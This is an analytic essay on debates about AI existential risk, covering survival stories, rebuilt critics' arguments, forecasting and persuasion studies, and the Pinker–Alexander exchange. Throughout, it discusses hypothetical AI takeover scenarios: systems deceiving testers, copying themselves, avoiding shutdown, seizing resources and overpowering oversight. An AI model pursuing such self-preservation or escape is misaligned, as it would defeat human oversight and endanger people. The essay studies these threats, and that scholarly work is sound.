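A survival story only works if the protection it describes lasts. Suppose engineers build brilliant AIs that care only about space and leave the Earth without hurting anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI companies would then go back to work on systems they could make money from. A ban is also hard to bring about, because small accidents are likely but may not alarm people enough, and accidents big enough to alarm everyone are less likely. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them.

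The philosophers say openly that they want sceptics to bear the burden of proof and explain how humanity will survive. That is fair only to sceptics who claim that people will be safe.

Even an optimist needn't pick one story. The four work like layers of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. If each has an even chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, all four fail only about 6% of the time. With a 70% chance for each, the risk falls below 1%:

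0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.008

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that nobody can rule out a significant risk without unreasonable confidence in these stories. Being 70% confident in any one story doesn't sound unreasonable, but the 70% for the last story applies to a world where the science hasn't stalled, no ban has held and powerful AIs already have reasons to destroy people. As with Carlsmith's later premises, people can easily choose a figure without really imagining that world.

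The result also depends on how long humanity has to survive. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 93% chance of lasting the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, but a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Dung's argument ends in 2100, while the two-premise argument covers a few thousand years. A critic who showed that oversight would work for a century would therefore answer much of Dung's argument but little of the two-premise one.

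The critic would also deny a different premise in each version. In Dung's version, an AI that people can always stop isn't capable of disempowering humanity, so reliable oversight makes the first premise false. In the two-premise version, the second premise is false because an AI can be extremely powerful and still lose. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that readers can turn the denial of each of Dung's premises into a survival story, but a critic who rejects "premise one" is unclear without specifying which version of the argument they mean.

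### One word in two premises

Numbered premises also let a critic accept each premise separately and object to how they fit together, as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon did in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). One premise of the argument they examine is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

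Müller and Cannon argue that the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises. In the orthogonality thesis it means skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal, and a system with that skill could have any goal, however silly. But they argue that a system would need general intelligence, the kind people have, to escape human control. That includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and a system with that ability might give up a silly or murderous goal. If they are right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises plausible.

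A proponent can reply that thinking about a goal doesn't require giving it up. A stamp collector may wonder whether stamps matter, admit that most people think they don't, and still go to the auction. Judging a goal takes some standard, and the AI would presumably use its own. Müller and Cannon need the further claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find certain goals wrong and would then stop wanting them. The disagreement is over that claim, and the reply doesn't settle it, since philosophers have argued about such claims for centuries.

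A proponent can also make the case without the word "intelligence", which appears in none of Dung's premises. The premises require an AI that would beat humanity if it tried, and one with enough skill at research, strategy and hacking might do so even if it never questioned its goals. Müller and Cannon would have to show that nobody can build an AI with that much skill without also giving it the ability to question its goals. Researchers can at least look for evidence on that by studying what capable systems do when given a foolish task.

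### Popular objections as numbered arguments

Objections as precise as Müller and Cannon's are rare. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that critics argue mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and name Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly exceptions. They rebuild three popular objections as numbered arguments and assess them. The paper is not quite the critics' own statement of their case, since one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

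The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In the rebuilt version, it does so by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, letting companies turn public attention to the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these effects and argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. They also point out that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another, though they accept that some trade-offs are real.

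The distraction argument is about what people should discuss, so it could be sound without making any of Dung's premises less likely to be true.

The second objection is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as greed, carelessness and poor regulation. Society has other reasons to deal with those, so it needn't spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeovers to learn which weaknesses matter most. They also suggest a counterexample in which scientists working separately each act sensibly but together produce something dangerous. A defender of the objection can call the scientists' lack of coordination a human weakness too, but if every possible disaster counts as human weakness, nobody can use the claim to decide what to do. Barnett and his co-authors likewise accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory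 that fits whatever happens.

The third objection is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. People can decide not to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy, or give an AI control of weapons, and they can switch the AI off. In the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and three co-authors added that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

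Swoboda and colleagues have the least confidence in the checkpoints that come after somebody has built a superintelligence. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This argument relies heavily on their definition of a superintelligence, which far exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. A system that fit this definition would probably defeat attempts to stop it. But the definition doesn't show that the system could do without human labour, which Richards and his co-authors had asked about. Whether it could depends on how good robots are at the time.

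They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree not to build it. No leading AI company joined the pause the open letter requested. The rebuilt conclusion is also too weak for critics, because it is only that humans have the *ability* to prevent a catastrophe, which the letter's signatories believed too. To disagree with them, a critic has to argue that humanity will use that ability.

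Swoboda and colleagues say they cared less about what any particular critic meant than about a plausible version of the reasoning. That makes the arguments easier to assess, but it also lets critics deny that the arguments are theirs.

### Where optimists and pessimists part

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, kept closer to what people had said. They had two language models separately extract arguments from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which scientists, executives and writers talk for two or three hours, and a third combine the results. The models listed each speaker's premises, including unstated ones that the argument seemed to depend on, and sorted them into five kinds: facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and moral judgements.

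The podcasts yielded 82 conclusions about human extinction, of which 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and found real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of these 1,072, they used the models to look for the earliest premise on which the speakers differed. The table compares the results with those of a random choice among the speakers' premises.

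| Kind of premise | First point of disagreement | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Moral judgement | 1% | 15% |

People who disagree about extinction rarely start from a disagreement about values. Truong and colleagues think most of the causal disputes reflect one deeper difference. Optimists see an AI as something engineers design, while pessimists see it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully controls. The high figure for definitions supports critics who ask for definitions before evidence.

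The percentages are rough. Each optimistic conclusion appears in up to 43 pairs, so a few unusual speakers could have a large effect. The researchers also cite earlier work in which language models were nearly as good as people at diagnosing disagreements but too often blamed causal beliefs, which come first in the table. But that tendency can't easily explain the whole gap between 1% and 15% for moral judgements.

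Their worked example compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The models extracted 12 premises from LeCun's argument. He argues that AI will reach human level gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that engineers can control AI through its design, and that safety will improve step by step, as it did with jet engines. He concludes that stories of doom are implausible because they assume a sudden superintelligence that wants to dominate. Yampolskiy's argument has 31 premises, including that nobody can test for every dangerous behaviour, that a system could deceive its testers, and that one failure could be final.

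According to the models, the two men disagree about control: LeCun holds that design can control AI behaviour, while Yampolskiy holds that nobody can control a superintelligence. In the models, this counts as a disagreement about facts, which means only that the speaker asserts something without giving a cause. But it is most of what the two are arguing about. The two claims could also both be true, if design can control every AI short of superintelligence.

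Laying out LeCun's premises also lets readers compare them with the arguments he rejects. Dung's version assumes neither a sudden arrival nor an inborn drive for power, so LeCun's objections to those assumptions don't apply to it. His claims about design and gradual safety work are relevant, but he would need to defend them in much more detail.

Speakers on both sides left premises unstated, and 96% of all the podcast's arguments about AI's risks and effects omitted at least one. Neutral arguments typically had nine premises, and optimistic ones had about one fewer. Pessimists left slightly less unstated than other speakers. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that proponents of the case for risk are vaguer than their critics.

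### Critics in academic journals

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of journal articles in September 2024 to examine the academic case for AI risk. They found 188 different papers and read the 81 that were peer-reviewed and mainly about existential risk from AI. They report "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and many definitions of AI that depend on comparing it with people. Some papers tie loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Harvey, for example, expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers found little about who owns the computers, which companies hold power, or how politics might change the outcome.

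These are fair complaints about those papers, and proponents who want academic respectability should take them seriously. But the search left out books, reports and blog posts, where proponents have published most of their arguments. Carlsmith's premises and Dung's don't mention consciousness, so refuting all the claims about conscious machines wouldn't refute either argument. The omission of companies and politics matters more, because Dung's second premise is a prediction about what companies and governments will do.

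Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has published a more direct attack. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), his article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distorts the way governments deal with digital technology. A white paper from his institute had made a similar case the year before. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), that paper finds three connected fallacies in predictions of doom:

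- Machines could have a general intelligence like that of humans.
- They would have human-like goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves.
- Superior calculating power would give them unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

Each of these resembles part of Dung's argument, but not closely enough to refute it. Dung thinks an AI could disempower humanity without being generally intelligent, if it were good enough in a few important fields. Instrumental convergence implies only that machines would have a reason to avoid being switched off before they finish their tasks, not that they would have a human urge to survive. An AI would also only have to overpower people, which doesn't require unlimited control.

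The third point is still the most promising, because a limited version of it is plausible and would count against Dung's first premise. Factories, courts and armies depend on human cooperation, which an AI can't get by calculation alone. Dung partly answers this by predicting that people will hand over control of important infrastructure for efficiency. That prediction is about institutions, which a scholar of technology policy may understand better than an engineer. Mueller makes a similar point in Georgia Tech's announcement of the article: "Computer scientists often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". That is a reason to listen to other people as well, but it doesn't show that any premise is false.

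### Whether critics have written what they ask for

Nobody has written a canonical statement of the case against AI risk. Mueller comes closest, with a journal article that makes three claims readers can dispute, but he can't speak for other critics. He considers AGI an illusion, while LeCun expects AI to reach human level step by step as engineers improve its safety, and Barnett expects AIs to become vastly smarter than people. No single text could represent all three, just as none could represent both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Critics who think this excuses them from writing a standard statement should accept the same excuse from proponents.

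Critics have an advantage over proponents because they can reject a valid argument by doubting one premise, without any theory of what will happen instead. Müller and Cannon, for example, made their objection without a forecast. But LeCun calls the stories of doom implausible, and Georgia Tech introduces Mueller's research as evidence that fears of extinction are misplaced. Both are claims about the future and need their own support.

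The four survival stories give such critics a convenient way to supply it. LeCun seems to rely on alignment by design, with oversight improving alongside, while Mueller's first fallacy suggests a technical plateau. Each could say how likely his story is and what he expects if it fails. If AI then became powerful despite Mueller's doubts, readers would know whether he had another reason to expect people to be safe.

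## Studies of skeptics who were given the argument

Critics who ask for a clear statement of the AI risk case, and proponents who try to write one, expect it to achieve something. It might persuade people, help them understand a view they still reject, or show both sides which claim they disagree about. The last two can happen without anyone changing their mind. If a clear statement did none of these things, it would be hard to argue that proponents have a duty to write one.

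### Eighty hours with the argument

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Although participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, neither group changed the other's views much.

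Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never really encountered the argument, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb it. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series and other recommended texts, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

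The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, with five skeptics raising their estimates and four lowering them. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that drop can be attributed to the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously.

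This is good evidence against the idea that informed sceptics only need more time with the argument. It is weaker evidence about sceptics in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and their sceptics had already spent the summer of 2022 in the tournament without coming to share the experts' worry. Sceptics selected this way are probably harder to persuade than others.

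### Newcomers move more easily

Nate Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew.

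| Earlier knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row reflects only two people out of ten changing their minds, so it is weak evidence about experts. The other rows fit the 2023 study, since people who had heard the argument before had mostly updated their views already. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

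An older classroom report has the same weaknesses to a greater degree. In 2011 Geoff Anders of Leverage Research spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes, trying to convince them that an AI would kill everybody. He led the students to produce the ideas themselves, and by the end they expected AI to have a larger and worse effect than they had first thought. Readers of *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a LessWrong post about the report, pointed out that Anders had presented mostly one side, had invited nobody who disagreed and had no control group. One suggested teaching another class that aliens were about to invade. Anders answered that he had been testing a method of persuading students, not how they would respond to a balanced presentation.

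His readers also found a flaw in the argument. It relied on the claim that an AI with almost any goal would kill people. One reader replied that almost any possible computer program would crash, but programmers don't pick programs at random. Erhardt's sixteen statements have the same flaw, which evidently didn't stop the students from becoming more worried.

Persuasion is therefore a poor test of an argument. Experiments with chatbots show this more rigorously, though they aren't about AI risk. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for it. The model was effective at convincing them. When a text wins over newcomers, its proponent learns that it is readable and that newcomers had no ready answer to it, but both would also be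 true of a well-written defense of a false theory.

Research on chatbots also offers some evidence that an argument doesn't have to be long to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers told it to be as short as possible while still persuasive, it used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and its effect didn't measurably weaken. The effect did weaken when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. The short conversations still contained about two-thirds as many factual claims as the long ones, or roughly 30 claims per thousand words instead of 21.

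This supports critics who think the AI risk case could be much shorter. But the chatbot was arguing against claims about past events, for which records and measurements exist. Several premises of the AI risk case are about systems that nobody has built, so a proponent who cuts the padding may be left with fewer facts than the chatbot had.

### Understanding without agreeing

At the end of the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant for the best arguments on each side. The arguments each group gave for its own view matched well with those the other group gave for it. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case rests on theory without real examples. The worried participants attributed the same points to them. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported that the worried group relied on fast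 progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and careless competition between companies.

The researchers sorted the sceptics' own reasons under six headings, and the worried group's summary leaves out two of them: that there is too little evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon. Participants sometimes complained that the other side misunderstood them. Still, most of them could explain a position they rejected, which many people who argue about AI online can't do, and that makes their 80 hours of disagreement easier to respect.

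People can also change their answers without becoming better judges. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot made people believe fewer falsehoods but gave them no lasting skill at spotting new ones. The same may be true of a person who leaves a lecture 12 points more worried, and none of the surveys at Harvard asked anyone to explain the argument.

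Surveys of experts measure something narrower still, which is whether they know the vocabulary. Field, whose finding that 63% of AI experts had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence came up earlier, asked about three other terms as well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. For "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. It was 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

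Experts can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Since 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% of the experts must have accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing its name. Those experts don't need the idea explained to them. However, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term, so some of the vocabulary probably does come with arguments that critics haven't considered.

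### Which text experts would rather read

In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI risk to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More is Different for AI* came first overall. An essay by Ajeya Cotra came second to last, and the recording of Carlsmith's talk on his six premises came last.

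The text closest to what Chalmers had asked for did worst with people who build AI systems. They said they disliked philosophical approaches and speculation, and wanted evidence and the views of other AI researchers. It is reasonable for a philosopher to want premises and for an engineer to want experiments, but a text that satisfies one may bore or irritate the other, so proponents who produce a list of premises have answered only some of their critics.

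The ranking is unreliable. When participants rated how much they liked each text, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Vael Gates's own talk 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample this small. Everybody received the texts in the same order with the authors' names attached, so a famous name may have helped. Commenters on Gates and Burns's post raised the more serious problem that the winning series hardly argues that AI could cause a catastrophe. People may have liked it because agreeing with it required them to believe so little. Nobody asked participants how far each text had changed their minds, so a low rating for Carlsmith could mean that he explained the argument badly, or that he explained it clearly and they rejected it.

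Conversation may do better than any text. Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including the alignment problem and the incentives a system might have to seek power. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interviewer can start with the point the listener is stuck on, as Soares and Mowshowitz both wanted. But the effect could have been small, it needn't have made the researchers more worried, and some may have overstated it because they enjoyed talking to the interviewer.

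### What the two groups disagreed about

The 2023 study was most useful for identifying where the two sides disagreed. Its participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the danger, and the groups made forecasts on 33 of them. They wanted to find events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical sceptic and a typical worried participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. Averaging over both possible answers, weighted by how likely each was, they expected the question to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of only 5%.

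Part of the reason is the limit Carlsmith described on how far people can expect to change their own minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can't consistently see more than a 0.6% chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 20%, so sceptics this confident must expect to stay sceptical. The groups also cared about different evidence. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried group, while the sceptics looked for lethal new technologies or an AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. A finding that changed one group's view would therefore often not change the other's.

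On longer timescales the two groups were surprisingly close. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work of the mind, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
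| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

These sceptics accepted that powerful AI will come and could go terribly wrong, but they expected it to take centuries longer to dominate, thought that killing every human would stay difficult, and trusted society to respond. A critic and a proponent who began with "Is AI an existential risk?" could argue for weeks without discovering that they were about 400 years apart on when AI would dominate and ten percentage points apart on the long-run danger. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed more about what happens after things start to go wrong than about whether companies would want such systems.

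The study defined an "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A world in which AIs permanently rule over billions of living people wouldn't count, although the case for AI risk includes that outcome. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think that kind of takeover was more likely. Reading the fall from 25% to 20% as growing optimism would therefore misrepresent that participant's view.

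The groups based their forecasts on different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also doubted that arguments with several theoretical steps help predict the future. A numbered list of premises is that kind of argument, so they would give it little weight however clearly it was worded. They could still use the list to see which step they should look for real examples of, so proponents have a reason to write it even if it converts no one.

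### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the organisers scored the first 38 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

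All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved fast, so multiplying the four probabilities together, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates their advantage. On any single question the advantage is between two and four to one. If a sceptic counted a factor of four directly against their view of the danger, their estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.5%. Even a factor of 65 would raise it only to about 7%, well short of the worried group's 20%. The factor shouldn't count so directly, because the institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that people's accuracy had no clear connection with how much existential risk they expected.

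Later forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Forecasters have done better over short periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for AI's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters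 were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The skeptics of 2023 wrote down their reasons, so readers can see which ones this record weakens. The claim that 2100 is too soon looks much weaker than it did, and so does a forecast that AI will become dominant in 2450, if that forecast assumed slow technical progress. The record barely weakens the arguments that killing everyone would be difficult or that society could respond, because no mathematics result bears on either.

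## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026

The sceptics of 2023 had months to study the argument, but in September 2026 a far larger audience met its conclusion in a few lines on X. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The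 problem with P(doom)*, treats that figure as an example of making up a number.

Coxon then told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies believe, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that the media rarely separate the two kinds of claim. A viewer who trusts Coxon learns that well-informed people are frightened. That is some evidence of danger, but it gives the viewer no premise to examine.

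Much of the reaction was about motives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction claim a story imposed by the AI industry. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, and replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting those accusations for reasons of their own. Any of these claims could be true without changing how likely the premises of the AI risk case are.

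### A challenge and three long replies

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written several popular books on reason and progress, had long doubted the case for AI risk. In a passage that Cowen reposted on his blog Marginal Revolution (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023), Pinker said that people who fear AI "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning" and throw in one dubious assumption after another. Cowen called this harsh but not far from his own view.

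On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had once asked Cowen for a probability, told Pinker on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". He offered to debate Pinker publicly anywhere, at any time. Alexander also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that they are untrustworthy because they live unconventionally.

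Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander warmly and denied ever having criticised him personally. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also listed four arguments and invited Alexander to answer them.

Alexander (2026) did so on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He promises to take the arguments in order first and then turn to Pinker's honour, because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker (2026) answered again on 23 November, at much greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The magazine Quillette, which published both of Pinker's pieces, estimates a reading time of 52 minutes for this one and eight for his September letter.

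### How far the GPT argument goes

Pinker first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a scale from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered with an argument about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. In premises, it is roughly this:

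1. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6.
2. If models keep improving like this, they will at some point become more intelligent than humans.

So AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans. Alexander says his argument needs nothing more complicated or philosophically doubtful than this.

The second premise is the doubtful one. A child is taller at ten than at seven and taller at thirteen than at ten, but will never be three metres tall. People know roughly how tall adults grow because they have seen many adults, but nobody has seen a finished AI. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as today's level or just below the human one. By itself, that argument is a reason to be unsure where the ceiling is. But human brains show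 that matter can be at least as intelligent as a human, and Alexander can point to an internal OpenAI model that recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, which makes a ceiling below human level no longer believable, at least in mathematics.

Pinker's record also counts against him. He and Alexander both took part in a long email debate about language models in 2022. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if somebody puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could answer this one correctly.

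Alexander slightly overstates this record. He says Pinker "tripled down" in 2023, but he quotes Pinker as doubting that AI would "improve exponentially", and someone can doubt that and still expect AI to improve. Three poor forecasts about the limits of AI are a good reason to discount Pinker's next one, but they aren't evidence about what goals a highly intelligent AI would have.

To show that "more intelligent" means something, Alexander points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. Newer AI models are also better than older ones at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting politics. The AI comparison is weaker than it looks, since any abilities that improve over time will show the same pattern. New phones have better cameras and better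 screens than old ones, but neither improvement causes the other. Comparing models of the same age would be a better test. Alexander's stronger point is that many of these abilities improved without anyone specifically training them.

Even so, his conclusion doesn't depend on *g*. If AI surpasses people at research, planning and persuasion, the danger is much the same whether or not one underlying ability explains all three.

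The larger problem is that the GPT argument covers little of the case for AI risk. It supports only the claim that AI will become smarter than humans, which even a critic like Barnett accepts. It leaves open whether such an AI will pursue its own goals, whether those goals will be the wrong ones, whether it could overpower humanity, and whether people would stop it in time. It doesn't even establish the first of Carlsmith's six premises, which is about systems that also make plans and understand what power would do for them.

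Alexander offered the argument as an answer to an objection about intelligence, and it is a good answer. A reader who mistook it for the whole case would reasonably find the case thin.

### Which of Pinker's objections deny a premise

Pinker has raised other objections, in these pieces and elsewhere. He denies a premise in some of them, and others are about a story or a number.

| Objection | What it would refute | What it leaves standing |
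|---|---|---|
| Intelligence isn't one quantity that grows up to omniscience | A superintelligence that can do anything | An AI good enough at the few skills that bring power |
| Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power | An inborn urge to dominate | Power as a means to other goals |
| AI relies on chips and electricity that people make | An AI that could do without people today | An AI that runs its own factories later |
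| The paperclip and "AI 2027" scenarios are preposterous | Those two stories | Other routes to the same result |
| The odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points" | The precision of the numbers | The premises behind them |

The objection about omniscience attacks a claim that the AI risk case doesn't need. Dung's version, for example, requires only an AI that surpasses people in a few important fields. But the point about observation and experiment is serious, and the GPT argument doesn't answer it. Even a very clever doctor needs a test to find out a patient's blood type. If an AI's plans depend on slow experiments, people have more time to notice the plans, so this objection bears on whether the AI could win. A proponent can answer that a clever doctor orders fewer and better tests. The two sides would then have to argue about how much experimenting a takeover requires, which is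 a narrower question than the nature of intelligence.

Pinker made the objection about power in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, writing that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. Proponents agree, since this is close to their own orthogonality thesis. Pinker's point refutes the idea that machines will inherit the ambitions of male apes, but instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such ambitions. To deny instrumental convergence, he would need an argument like Thorstad's, that an agent may find power useful without trying to get it.

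The objection that AI depends on people for chips and electricity comes closest to the centre of the dispute. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker treats this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand power over to the machines. The dependence protects people as long as an AI that killed everyone would also cut off its own electricity. That protection ends if people automate the power stations, mines and chip factories. So the objection denies a premise of the catastrophe argument for now, and whether it still does in twenty years depends on what companies and governments choose to automate. Pinker, a psychologist, and Alexander, a psychiatrist, have no special authority on that question, and both could draw on what economists know about automation.

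### "AI 2027" as a target

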